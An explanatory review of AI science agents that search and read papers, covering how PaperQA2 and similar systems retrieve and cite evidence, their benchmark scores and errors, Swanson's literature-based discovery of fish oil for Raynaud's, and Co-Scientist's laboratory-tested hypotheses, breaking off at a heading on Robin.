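# AI science agents that read the literature, and what reading papers contributes to discovery

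## What is a literature-reading science agent, and why ask what the reading adds?

A literature-reading science agent is a computer system that uses a language model to search for scientific papers and read them as part of research. It may then propose a hypothesis, plan an experiment or analyse data. Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos are well-known examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) classes Co-Scientist and Robin as agentic scientific systems, which plan and carry out chains of research tasks on a computer but have no fully automated laboratory.

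How much the papers contribute matters because they contain errors and are biased towards positive results. An AI system might also learn directly from raw data, which are measurements such as gene sequences and images without a written account of what they mean. King points out that instruments produce more of this data than people alone can analyse. Some safety researchers would also like scientific AI to know little about people, and papers contain a good deal of information about their authors.

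### Language models, agents and ablations

*Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) defines a language model as a model that estimates how probable words are given their context. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its estimates fit a very large body of text. That text includes textbooks and papers, so a model that predicts it well also learns many facts.

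On its own, a model only produces text. The simplest way to connect it to the literature is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program fetches passages that look relevant to a question and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input. In an agent, the model chooses which actions to take, and software carries them out. If the model writes a search query, for example, the software runs it and returns the results, and the model then chooses what to do next.

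Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) show one run of such a loop in *BioVerge*. They gave their agent two terms, heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes), and asked for a new relation between them. The agent queried a database for known relations and found none. It then proposed that heavy metals cause the disease through oxidative stress and inflammation, which harm the blood vessels of the retina. It looked for articles only afterwards, in a second stage meant to criticise the proposal. A search on both terms found nothing. A wider search returned five abstracts, on cancer, kidney damage, a worm, an alga and herbal antioxidants, and the agent scored its own hypothesis at 75 out of 100. Because the agent proposed the mechanism before it had opened any articles, the mechanism must have come from the model's training.

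Researchers measure what one part of a system contributes with an ablation, in which they remove that part, run the system again and compare the scores. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on 177 relations involving diabetes that first appeared in papers that year. The model had to choose the type of each relation from a list of twelve. It matched the published answer in 36.7% of cases with nothing to look up, 43.4% with retrieved articles and 32.2% with retrieved entries from a database of relations. The order of the two sources reversed when the researchers restricted their full agent to one source at a time. It scored 28.3% with articles alone and 32.2% with database entries alone, compared with 38.4% with every source available. Five points on a test of this size is about nine answers, so both sets of figures are weak evidence, but the reversal does suggest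 that the value of a source depends on the rest of the system.

### Three routes from papers to an AI system

Training is the least visible route. A model's trained-in knowledge is the facts and habits of reasoning it can use from its parameters alone. *Memory in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes tests of whether a model can retrieve facts this way. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's recall of a fact depends strongly on how often the fact occurred in the training text. If the same holds for papers, a model will know famous results well and obscure ones poorly or not at all.

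Run-time reading means looking up and reading papers while working on a task. An agent that does this can find papers that appeared after its model's training ended, and papers too obscure for the model to have retained.

A science agent can also use papers indirectly, through databases and labels that people have made from them. A curated database is a structured collection of facts or measurements, checked and labelled to a common standard. Bhasuran, Murugesan and Natarajan (2023), in *Literature Based Discovery (LBD)*, list several that draw on text mining of the literature, among them OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders, and STRING, which records interactions between proteins. A program that learns from such records may succeed partly because of papers, even if it never processes a sentence of English. For example, the database in Yang and colleagues' test holds about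 10.6 million relations that software extracted from 8.9 million publications, so the test compared two forms of the same literature when it compared articles with database entries.

### What remains when search is off

Most ablations of reading switch off the search tool and keep the same model, which removes only run-time reading. The model still has what it absorbed from papers in training, any database it can query, and anything it learned from labels that people extracted from papers.

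*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives a good measure of how much reading adds to what a model learned in training. Its system, Theorizer, uses GPT-4.1 to write general laws about topics in artificial intelligence. The model wrote laws either from its trained-in knowledge alone or after receiving evidence from up to 100 papers per question. The researchers then derived predictions from each law and searched papers from the following six months for relevant results. When they had asked for accurate laws, these results supported 88% of the tested predictions if the model had not read papers and 90% if it had. When they had asked for novel laws, the figures were 34% and 61%.

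The two-point gap measures what fresh reading adds to a model that already remembers older papers, so it doesn't show that papers hardly matter. The larger gap for novel laws is more interesting but is based on less evidence. Later papers tested only 34 of the 799 novel laws written from memory, against 121 of the 790 written after reading. The papers the model read also included a year of results from after its training ended. As Jansen and colleagues acknowledge, negative results often go unreported, so a search for contradicting evidence will tend to find too little.

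Other papers report similar results. *AInstein* (2025) gave models the problems from 1,214 machine-learning papers without the solutions or any search. The models could produce feasible and often novel solutions, though they did worse when a problem needed ideas from another field. *AgenticSciML* (2025) removed a library of papers from a team of agents that designs numerical methods. On one task, the agents still reduced their score from 0.2829 to 0.00342 (lower is better) by proposing, criticising and testing solutions. They did better with the full library, and irrelevant papers misled them. The test with irrelevant papers is a useful control because it separates the benefit of relevant reading from any benefit of having more text.

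How much reading adds also depends on the size of the model. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested models with and without a passage containing the answer. Larger models answered more questions correctly from memory, and the passage improved their accuracy by a smaller proportion. An ablation on a small model may therefore overstate what reading would add to a large one.

Search can also distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because a live search may find the result the system is supposed to discover. To address this, *PACE* (2026) tests an agent on mathematical proofs with no web access, with live access, and with a frozen copy of the literature that excludes versions released after a cutoff date. The agent did better on all three measures with the frozen copy than with no web access.

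Removing trained-in knowledge is much harder, since it means changing the model. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on anonymised text so that they would learn the language without the facts. On one test of factual recall, a model with three billion parameters scored 3.8%, against 40.3% for the same design trained on ordinary text. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes making a model forget only one scientific result, together with its paraphrases, supporting steps and anything else that implies it, then testing whether the model can derive the result again. Yang reports no experiment. The hard part is presumably finding everything that implies the result without also removing what the model would need to derive it.

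### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The best-known case for discovery by reading is older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed from his reading that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels spasm in the cold and the fingers and toes lose circulation.

*EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, describes Swanson's steps. He searched the literature on Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched the literature on these blood properties, looking for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil lowers viscosity and makes red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds a similar link through platelets, the cell fragments that start clotting.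 Platelets clump together more in Raynaud's patients, and a fatty acid in fish oil reduces clumping. Different researchers had published the two halves of the argument, but nobody had put them together.

In the general scheme, one literature links A (fish oil) to B (blood viscosity), another links B to C (Raynaud's syndrome), and no publication links A to C, so that link becomes a hypothesis. Swanson called such material "undiscovered public knowledge", and the search for it became known as literature-based discovery. The scheme finds candidate hypotheses but doesn't prove them. For example, the chain of terms leaves out the direction of each effect. If fish oil thickened the blood, the same chain would suggest that it makes Raynaud's worse.

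A controlled trial by Ralph Digiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College soon provided a test. Swanson drew attention to it in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), and the full report appeared as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). The trial randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack in the cold rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. In primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of eleven patients who took fish oil, compared with one of nine who took olive oil. They found no such benefit in secondary Raynaud's.

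Kastrin and colleagues write that clinical research later confirmed the hypothesis. That is a strong claim to base on one small trial, which found a benefit in one form of the disease. The trial did support the link from A to C, but it mainly measured finger blood pressure, blood flow and time to onset, which don't show whether thinner blood was the reason.

### Automating the search for missing links

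Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later turned part of the method into a program, Arrowsmith. As Bekhuis (2006) explains in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, the user supplies a set of titles about A and another about C, and the program lists the terms they share. Many words appear in both sets without suggesting a meaningful link, so Arrowsmith discards several thousand common ones and lets the user keep only certain categories, such as dietary factors. This procedure is called closed discovery because A and C are both known at the start. In open discovery, the program starts with only one of them and has to find the other.

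Later systems read more than titles. Some counted words in abstracts, and others mapped words to standard medical concepts so that synonyms counted as one term. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) describes KnIT, which built a network of factual statements extracted from papers and used it to propose new enzymes that act on p53, a protein important in cancer.

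Candidate links turned out to be easy to find, but it was hard to pick out the good ones. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked the terms indirectly connected to Raynaud's by how many intermediate terms they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, using only records from before 1986, raised fish oil from 141st place to 45th by filtering out unhelpful terms and changing the ranking rule. The system's developers knew what they were looking for, which was usual. Bekhuis notes that most systems of this kind were validated by finding Swanson's links again.

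It is also unclear how much Swanson's own success depended on open discovery. *EpiphaNet* describes a search that started from Raynaud's and worked outward, while *Extending the mutual information measure* states that he did not use open discovery in this case. If he had fish oil in mind from early on, his reading contributed more to the argument for the link than to the idea.

*LLM4SR* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the older programs could only predict relations between pairs of terms and did not account for the context a scientist would consider. A language model can write a whole hypothesis, and it may not need to search at all. *LLM4SR* describes MOOSE-Chem, a study of 51 chemistry papers from 2024, each annotated with its background and the outside idea it drew on. Given the background, models whose training data ended in 2023 identified a high proportion of those ideas.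 Choosing a promising idea is easier than thinking of one, but this is much the same step that ranked fish oil 1,025th, and the models did it using knowledge from their training.

### The jobs that reading might do

A single score for a whole system cannot show where in the research the papers helped. At least six functions of reading need separate tests, and the Raynaud's case has an example of each.

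- Choosing a question: Swanson had to settle on Raynaud's as a problem worth pursuing.
- Proposing a mechanism: fish oil might help by making blood flow more easily.
- Checking novelty: somebody had to establish that no one had already published the link.
- Choosing experiments: the Albany researchers ran a placebo-controlled trial and included both forms of the disease.
- Writing protocols: patients took twelve capsules a day, and the researchers measured blood flow in water baths at four temperatures from 40 °C down to 10 °C.
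- Interpreting results: the researchers had to decide what a benefit in primary but not secondary Raynaud's meant.

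## How do these agents find and read papers, and how often are they right?

Papers can help with these jobs only if an agent finds the right ones and reads them correctly. PaperQA2 is a useful system to start with because its developers published its prompts, settings and ablations. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, released it in 2024.

### From a question to a cited answer

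*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo chooses among four tools, which search for papers, gather evidence, follow citations and write the answer. The researchers used the system to check whether claims in biology papers were contradicted by other papers. One claim, from a 2010 study of colorectal cancer, was that patients lived longer if their tumours contained more of a protein called LEF1.

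To check a claim like this, the agent writes a search query, such as "LEF1 colorectal cancer survival 2010-2024", in which the range of years is optional. A search service such as Semantic Scholar returns a list of papers, twelve by default, and the program fetches the full text of those it can access. It splits each text into overlapping passages and computes an embedding for each passage, which is a list of numbers that represents it. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.

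The evidence tool also computes an embedding for the question and selects the 30 passages closest to it. A close match shows only that a passage is on the right subject, so a language model reads each passage alongside the question. The model summarises anything relevant and scores the passage out of ten, and the program ranks the passages again by these scores. The summaries are about 200 to 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 2,250 for a passage, so the system can consider much more text before it answers. This step also adds details such as the paper's journal and citation count, which could sway the answer.

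When a passage scores eight or more, the agent can follow citations from its paper, both back to earlier work and forward to papers that cite it. Most of these papers are irrelevant, so the program favours those linked by citation to several of its starting papers. In one example, it started from six papers that together cited 463 others, and dropped the 428 that only one of the six cited. It kept the one paper that four of them cited and the five that three of them cited. Of the 29 that two of them cited, it kept the six most cited overall, which brought the total to its limit of twelve.

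Finally, a language model receives the highest-ranked summaries, 15 by default, and writes an answer with references. It is instructed to cite only the documents it was given and to reply "I cannot answer" if they are not enough. In the LEF1 case, the system found a 2011 study in which patients with high LEF1 levels survived for less time and had more spread to the liver, so it marked the original claim as contradicted. A typical query cost between one and three dollars.

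Skarlinski and colleagues also tested which parts of the pipeline mattered. Accuracy fell significantly when they removed the summaries or replaced the agent's choices with a fixed sequence of steps. Following citations made the system more likely to find the right paper, though its effect on accuracy was less certain. Using weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the summaries worked worse than having no summaries at all, presumably because a weak model discards or garbles the passage that contains the answer.

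### Training a model to search

OpenScholar, built by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, also answers from a large collection of full-text papers. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) describes OpenScholar's test questions as requiring long answers, whereas PaperQA2's developers tuned their system on multiple-choice questions. Long answers are closer to what scientists want from a literature review, but they are harder to grade. Ai2 continued in this direction in October 2026 with AstaBrief, an open model with eight billion parameters that writes scientific reports with citations.

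In both PaperQA2 and OpenScholar, people designed much of the search behaviour, through fixed components, prompts or examples for the model to imitate. *PaperSearchQA* describes an attempt to teach a model to search by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This requires questions that a program can mark, so the developers had GPT-4.1 write about 60,000 questions from biomedical abstracts, giving each question a short answer, such as the name of a gene, and a list of acceptable synonyms. They also had half the questions reworded so that the model could not simply match the words of the abstract.

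During training, the model could search 16 million abstracts any number of times before answering. It received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the listed answer or a synonym, and 0 otherwise. Training gave it no guidance on which searches were good. Training maximised E[r(x, y)] − βD, where r is the reward for attempt y at question x and E is the average over many attempts. D measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour, and β sets the size of the penalty. When asked which type of alga causes mastitis in cattle, the trained model picked out the key terms, searched for "algae causing mastitis in cattle" and answered "Prototheca".

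A seven-billion-parameter model that reasoned step by step without searching answered 29.7% of the test questions correctly. With ordinary retrieval-augmented generation it scored 36.5%, and with PaperQA2's pipeline it scored 37.1%. Training the model with reinforcement learning raised its score to 51.0%. On a separate set of questions written by people, the trained model scored 44.8%, compared with 32.8% for PaperQA2. Some of the gain may come from learning the expected form of an answer, since a correct answer scored nothing if its wording wasn't on the list of accepted answers.

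So far, each question needs only one abstract, and the system doesn't read full papers. With more training, the model's behaviour became less varied, and it mostly extracted keywords, searched once and answered with little discussion of what it found. That is enough to look up a fact but would be a poor way to review a disputed topic.

### Scores on looking up a finding

PaperQA2's main test was LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about biology. Experts wrote the questions from recent papers, choosing obscure findings that appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally in no other paper. PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of the questions correctly. It declined to answer about a fifth of them, and 85.2% of the answers it gave were right.

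Skarlinski and colleagues gave the same questions to nine people who had a PhD in biology or a related science, or were studying for one. The participants had about a week, could use any online tool except AI, and earned more if they did well. They answered 67.7% of the questions correctly, and 73.8% of the answers they gave were right. The system got about as many questions right as the people but gave roughly half as many wrong answers, because it declined to answer more often. This result supports the word "superhuman" in the paper's title, but only on one measure and for one kind of question.

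In a later round of human testing, several people scored above 90% on questions that earlier participants had found much harder. The researchers discovered that other websites had copied some of the questions from GitHub and that a Google search led straight to the copies, so they threw out the affected results. PaperQA2 did not use Google and was not affected, but an agent with ordinary web search might have been.

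*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) roughly measures how much reading helps on LitQA2. Several language models scored far higher when they could use PaperQA2 than when they answered from memory. However, the testers had loaded PaperQA2 with the papers that the questions came from, so the right paper was much easier to find than it would be in the whole literature.

Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, replaced LitQA2 with LitQA3, in which the model has to write its own answer. It has 168 questions, most of them new, and belongs to a set of about 1,900 tasks in biology. The public leaderboard on Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* page, with results from early 2026, gives these best scores for tasks in which the model has to find the source itself:

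| What the model has to find and read | Best score |
|---|---|
| Clinical trial records | 93.3% |
| Patents | 90.9% |
| Text of research papers (LitQA3) | 85.1% |
| Tables in papers | 70.0% |
| Biological databases | 45.3% |
| Figures in papers | 42.6% |
| Supplementary files | 36.8% |

The LitQA3 score is from GPT-5.2 Pro, a general-purpose model that can search the web and run code. It is well above PaperQA2's score on the older test, even though the new test isn't multiple choice. Other testers got a similar result for the standard GPT-5.2. In June 2026, Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* page, part of a public collection of AI tests, reported 79.9% on LitQA3, compared with 81.5% in the original evaluation.

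Newer models have raised the average score across the whole benchmark further, from a best of 60.9% on the early leaderboard to the 82.1% that Google DeepMind later reported on its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* page. That average includes tasks such as designing DNA sequences and correcting laboratory protocols, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better reading.

Comparisons like these are also hard to interpret when each agent searches a different collection of papers. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) gives every agent the same search tools and limits searches to papers from before a set date. Its literature tasks include finding papers that match a difficult description, writing long answers to computer science questions and building a table that compares several studies. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues tested 57 agents on these and other research tasks, and concluded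 that AI was still far from solving research assistance.

### Scores on drawing a conclusion

The answer to each LitQA question is already written down in one place, but a researcher who wants to know whether a treatment works has to combine many studies, some of them weak. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tests whether an agent can do this, using about 9,200 questions from Cochrane reviews, in which experts collect and assess the studies on a medical question. The agent can search the web and read papers, but the test software blocks the review and other pages that give away its conclusion.

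A program then breaks the agent's conclusion and the experts' conclusion into single facts and compares them. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that agree with the experts, and recall is the share of the experts' facts that the agent included. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. The best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored an F1 of only 0.337.

An agent presumably loses marks for a true and useful statement that the reviewers left out, so a score of 0.337 does not mean that two thirds of what it wrote was false. But Princeton University's *SciConBench* page, which tests new models on the benchmark every month, reports that a high proportion of AI conclusions contradict the expert review on at least one fact. An agent that can find a stated result more than 80% of the time may still be unreliable when deciding what a body of evidence shows.

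### Missed papers and misread figures

An agent can miss a paper because it started searching in the wrong direction. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied failed searches on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In about 78% of the failures, the agent went wrong in its early exploration, typically by pursuing one possibility before looking at the others. On another test, GAIA, this happened in only about 6% of failures. The problem is likely to be worse for open-ended research questions than for questions about a named protein, which give the agent an obvious place to start.

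Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the agent list up to five possibilities, run a separate search for each and compare the evidence. On a small version of BrowseComp, this raised the score of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, from 46.7% to 60.0%. Five ordinary searches followed by a vote reached 56.7%, so most of the gain came from searching more than once, though the new method used fewer searches than the vote.

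Figures cause a different kind of error. LABBench2 asks the same type of question about a figure in three ways, and GPT-5.2 had the best score on all three. It answered 66.3% correctly when given the image, 64.4% when given the whole paper and 42.6% when it had to find the paper. The model therefore misread about a third of figures even when given the image. Having to pick out the right figure within a paper lowered its score by only about 2 points, and having to find the paper lowered it by another 22.

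PaperQA2 could not read figures. In *Introducing PaperQA3*, White, Braza and colleagues (2026) describe a successor that can, and that Kosmos uses to search the literature. Their example is about AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A figure in the original AlphaFold2 paper shows that removing only the component that handles three-dimensional geometry made little difference, though many researchers had credited the system's success to that component. The paper's text didn't mention this result. PaperQA3 found the figure, zoomed in to estimate the effect and reported that it was modest, adding that the component mattered more in combination with another part of the system.

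The agent decides when to look at a figure. The developers chose this over showing the model every figure from every candidate paper, because irrelevant figures can confuse it. However, the agent may never open a figure whose importance is not clear from the text.

### Citations that do not support the claim

A language model that writes from memory can cite a paper that does not exist. Agents like PaperQA2 are much less likely to do this because they cite from a list of retrieved documents, and a program can check each reference against that list. The more common problem is citing a real paper that doesn't support the sentence it's cited for.

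Skarlinski and colleagues measured accuracy with WikiCrow, a version of PaperQA2 that writes encyclopedia articles about human genes. Experts checked statements from its articles and from Wikipedia articles on the same genes, without knowing which was which. The cited source failed to support 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. WikiCrow left 3.5% of its statements uncited, compared with 13.6% for Wikipedia.

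Of WikiCrow's 23 unsupported statements, the researchers found that twelve contradicted their sources or went beyond them, ten were probably true but had a wrong or too general citation, and one was trivial. The twelve errors of reasoning are more serious for a science agent because they can carry over into a hypothesis or an experiment, while a wrong citation mostly wastes a reader's time. Wikipedia is a fairly low standard for comparison, since many of its articles on genes get little attention. A comparison with expert review articles would be more demanding.

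### Papers that contradict each other

The LEF1 case came from a larger search for contradictions. Skarlinski and colleagues extracted about 35 claims from each of 93 biology papers and had the system look for published evidence against them. It flagged an average of 2.34 claims per paper. Experts who read the system's reasoning and the passages it cited agreed with 70% of the flags they checked. The researchers concluded that biology papers contain, on average, at least 1.64 contradicted claims.

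That estimate relies on experts who had already seen the system's argument. In a second test, experts judged whether the same passages contradicted the claim without seeing the argument. They agreed with the system on about 60% of claims and with one another on about 75%, while random guesses would match their judgments half the time. The researchers suspect that the system is overconfident, and if so, 1.64 may not be a safe lower limit.

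Two papers can also disagree without either being wrong. For instance, the system flagged an old claim that a family of proteins called GBPs occurs only in the fluid interior of human fibroblasts, a type of cell. Later studies had found GBPs in other parts of the cell. An agent that gives the old and new papers equal weight would report this progress as a controversy, so it has to consider dates and methods as well as conclusions.

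### Retracted and fabricated papers

White and colleagues report that language models tend to treat any source they receive as reliable. PaperQA3 therefore gives the model information about each document, including whether the journal has retracted it and whether the journal is predatory, meaning it publishes papers for a fee with little or no real review. This should help with known cases, but it can't help with a fabricated paper that nobody has reported, because its records look the same as a genuine paper's.

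To catch that paper, a model would have to detect a problem in the study itself. In the nearest test in LABBench2, the model must explain why experts excluded a study from a systematic review. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 90.0%. But the question includes the fact that the study is unsuitable, and experts exclude many studies only because they address a slightly different question from the review. The score shows that models can often explain a rejection when the prompt mentions it. A more direct test would be to plant retracted and fabricated papers among ordinary search results and count how many the agent used as evidence.

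### Papers and files out of reach

Many papers are behind paywalls, so a search service can list papers whose text the agent has no right to open. PaperQA2 skips these papers. Its answer may then rely only on the studies it could open, and a reader may not realise that better evidence exists. No agent can read results that scientists never published, many of which are negative.

Supplementary files are often free to download but difficult for models to use. They hold much of the detail scientists need to repeat or check a study, such as full methods and complete tables of measurements. Laurent and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes largely from the variety of formats, since one paper may come with spreadsheets, PDFs and images. Models score higher on these files with web search, but the best score is still less than half the score for the main text.

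Benchmarks probably understate the problem of access. White and colleagues say they try to build theirs around open papers, so that scores reflect the quality of the agent and not its subscriptions. This makes comparisons between agents fairer, but it also means a score of 85% applies to papers the agent could open. In a field where most important work is behind a paywall, the same agent would do worse.

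## What have Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos found, and which parts came from papers?

Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos use the kind of reading tested above to propose things that nobody has published, and scientists have checked some of their proposals in the laboratory. Google built Co-Scientist. FutureHouse built Robin, whose two literature agents, Crow and Falcon, are based on PaperQA2. Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, which shares some researchers with FutureHouse. Nature published the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin in May 2026.

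All three systems also draw on knowledge from training, on data or databases, and on human experts who choose among their suggestions. A successful experiment therefore doesn't by itself show that the result depended on reading papers.

### How Co-Scientist produces and ranks hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that all run on Google's Gemini 2.0 model but have different instructions. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language and can attach papers or data. A supervisor agent then divides up the work.

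The generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the web for papers, summarises them and builds on the summary. It also simulates debates between experts, and looks for untested assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true. The reflection agent reviews the hypotheses, first quickly and without searching, to throw out obviously bad ideas, and then more fully with a literature search. For a closer check, it breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and judges each separately. Without the literature search, the agent gave high novelty scores to ideas that others had already published.

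The evolution agent tries to improve the leading hypotheses by combining them, simplifying them or reading more papers to fill gaps in the reasoning. The revised versions enter the competition alongside the originals, so a bad revision can't displace a good idea. Another agent summarises the criticisms that keep coming up, and the software adds the summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

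The ranking agent runs a tournament to decide which hypotheses are best. It compares them two at a time, and for the leading ones it simulates a debate over several turns before picking a winner. The results determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, a measure that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. In the standard version, hypothesis A has an expected score against hypothesis B of

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

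where R_A and R_B are their current ratings. After the match, A's rating changes by K(S_A − E_A). S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how far one match can move a rating.

Every new hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts with an Elo rating of 1200. Suppose one is matched against an established hypothesis rated 1400, and K is 32, a common value in chess. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, rising to 1224, and its opponent drops to 1376. If it loses, it drops by only about 8 points, because its lower rating already made a loss likely. A good hypothesis can therefore climb quickly even if it is added late.

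Gottweis and colleagues tracked the ratings across 203 research goals and found that later hypotheses scored higher than earlier ones. But a language model decided every match, so the rise shows only that the system got better at producing hypotheses that the model rates highly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, likewise says that whenever a model's review or debate settles the result, somebody still has to check that the verdict is valid.

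Human experts ranked Co-Scientist only slightly above three ordinary models. They ranked the four systems' outputs on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36. If the systems were equally good, each would average about 2.5. Eleven goals are too few to be confident in such a small difference.

### Drugs for leukaemia

Laboratory tests are better evidence than ratings. The main tests were of existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and oncologists chose five from its 30 top-ranked candidates. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the survival of leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect.

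Three out of five is hard to judge without knowing how the oncologists' own choices, or drugs picked at random from the same list, would have done in the same test. The oncologists also favoured drugs that act on several processes involved in relapse and resistance to treatment, so the result depends on their judgement as well as on the system.

Binimetinib, a melanoma drug and the most potent of the three, had also been tried in leukaemia before. It worked at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. But in a phase II trial, binimetinib alone had helped little in leukaemia patients with mutations in RAS genes whose disease had resisted many earlier treatments. Co-Scientist suggested using it as an early treatment instead. Yet in a later analysis, the system picked frail patients who had already had many treatments as the best group for the drug, on the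 grounds that it avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal medicines. Co-Scientist may be right about the interaction, but these patients sound a lot like the ones in the trial.

The researchers then set the system a harder task: to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, without expert feedback or scores from DepMap, a database of the genes that cancer cells depend on. Experts chose three drugs from its list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with a build-up of misfolded proteins. The table gives KIRA6's IC50, the concentration that reduces cell survival by half, in each cell line. A lower IC50 means a stronger effect.

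| Cell line | Type of cell | IC50 of KIRA6 |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 nM |
| TK6 | Control, not leukaemia | 180 nM |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells, which suggests that a dose could kill the cancer and spare healthy tissue. But KIRA6 was barely more effective against NOMO-1 than against the control, and the last two leukaemia lines needed about five and ten times the concentration that harmed the control cells. The researchers suggest that the drug may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemias such as KG-1a. That could be right, but it needs testing in more than one such line.

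According to Co-Scientist's review, other researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in this leukaemia, though not with KIRA6, and Co-Scientist rated the KIRA6 hypothesis as moderately novel. So the target and a reason to attack it were already in the literature, and the new step was choosing a particular compound. This is a sensible way to look for drugs, but a smaller step than Swanson's from fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome.

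Co-Scientist also proposed drug combinations, which are expensive to search for in the laboratory because the number of possible combinations grows so fast with the number of drugs. The researchers tested seven combinations. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs mostly reinforced one another. In KG-1a cells, the drugs in some combinations reinforced one another, while those in others interfered with one another.

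### Liver fibrosis

The researchers asked Co-Scientist for new targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. They limited the search to epigenetic modifiers, proteins that change how active genes are without changing the DNA sequence. Experts selected three of the top-ranked targets, and Co-Scientist identified drugs that act on them. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced fibrosis in liver organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory, without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States as a cancer treatment.

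Gottweis and colleagues present this as an unexpected connection between cancer and liver disease, but Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to counter fibrosis. If so, the system mostly retrieved an idea already in the literature, though the organoid experiments are still useful as confirmation.

### The phage-island hypothesis

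The best-known result concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, which use phages to spread from cell to cell and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. One family makes its own capsid, the protein shell that holds the DNA, but has no tail. A phage needs a tail to attach to a bacterium and inject its DNA, and each tail fits only certain bacteria. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how this family had reached so many bacterial species.

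Their experiments had given them an answer they had not yet published, so they put the question to Co-Scientist. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the islands interact with the tails of diverse phages, which widens the range of bacteria the islands can enter. PsyPost covered the result in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, and wrote in the headline that the mystery had taken humans a decade.

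However, the group had already published a large part of the answer. In a 2023 paper in Cell Host & Microbe, Penadés's team reported that these islands make their own capsids and take tails from phages, and even the title mentioned stealing tails. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the researchers had given this paper to the system. The prompt was therefore more helpful than one might guess from the Nature paper, which describes the background information as minimal.

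The remaining discovery was that the tails could come from phages of different species. According to New Scientist, the team had assumed that an island could take a tail only from a phage in the same cell, and learned later that capsids could also pick up tails outside it. Penadés told the magazine that everything was already published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. On this account, the system did something useful that the experts had failed to do for some time. A sceptic can reply that the question is almost trivial when it comes with the 2023 paper. If an island takes tails from phages, and tails determine which bacteria a phage can infect, then taking a wider variety of tails is an obvious way to reach more species.

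Both descriptions fit Swanson's pattern, with the tail as the shared term. Reading mattered a lot here because the crucial fact was in a paper. Comparing two days with a decade is misleading, though, because the researchers' years of work included the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true. A good test would ask the same question without the 2023 paper, using a model whose training ended before that paper appeared.

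### Robin and macular degeneration

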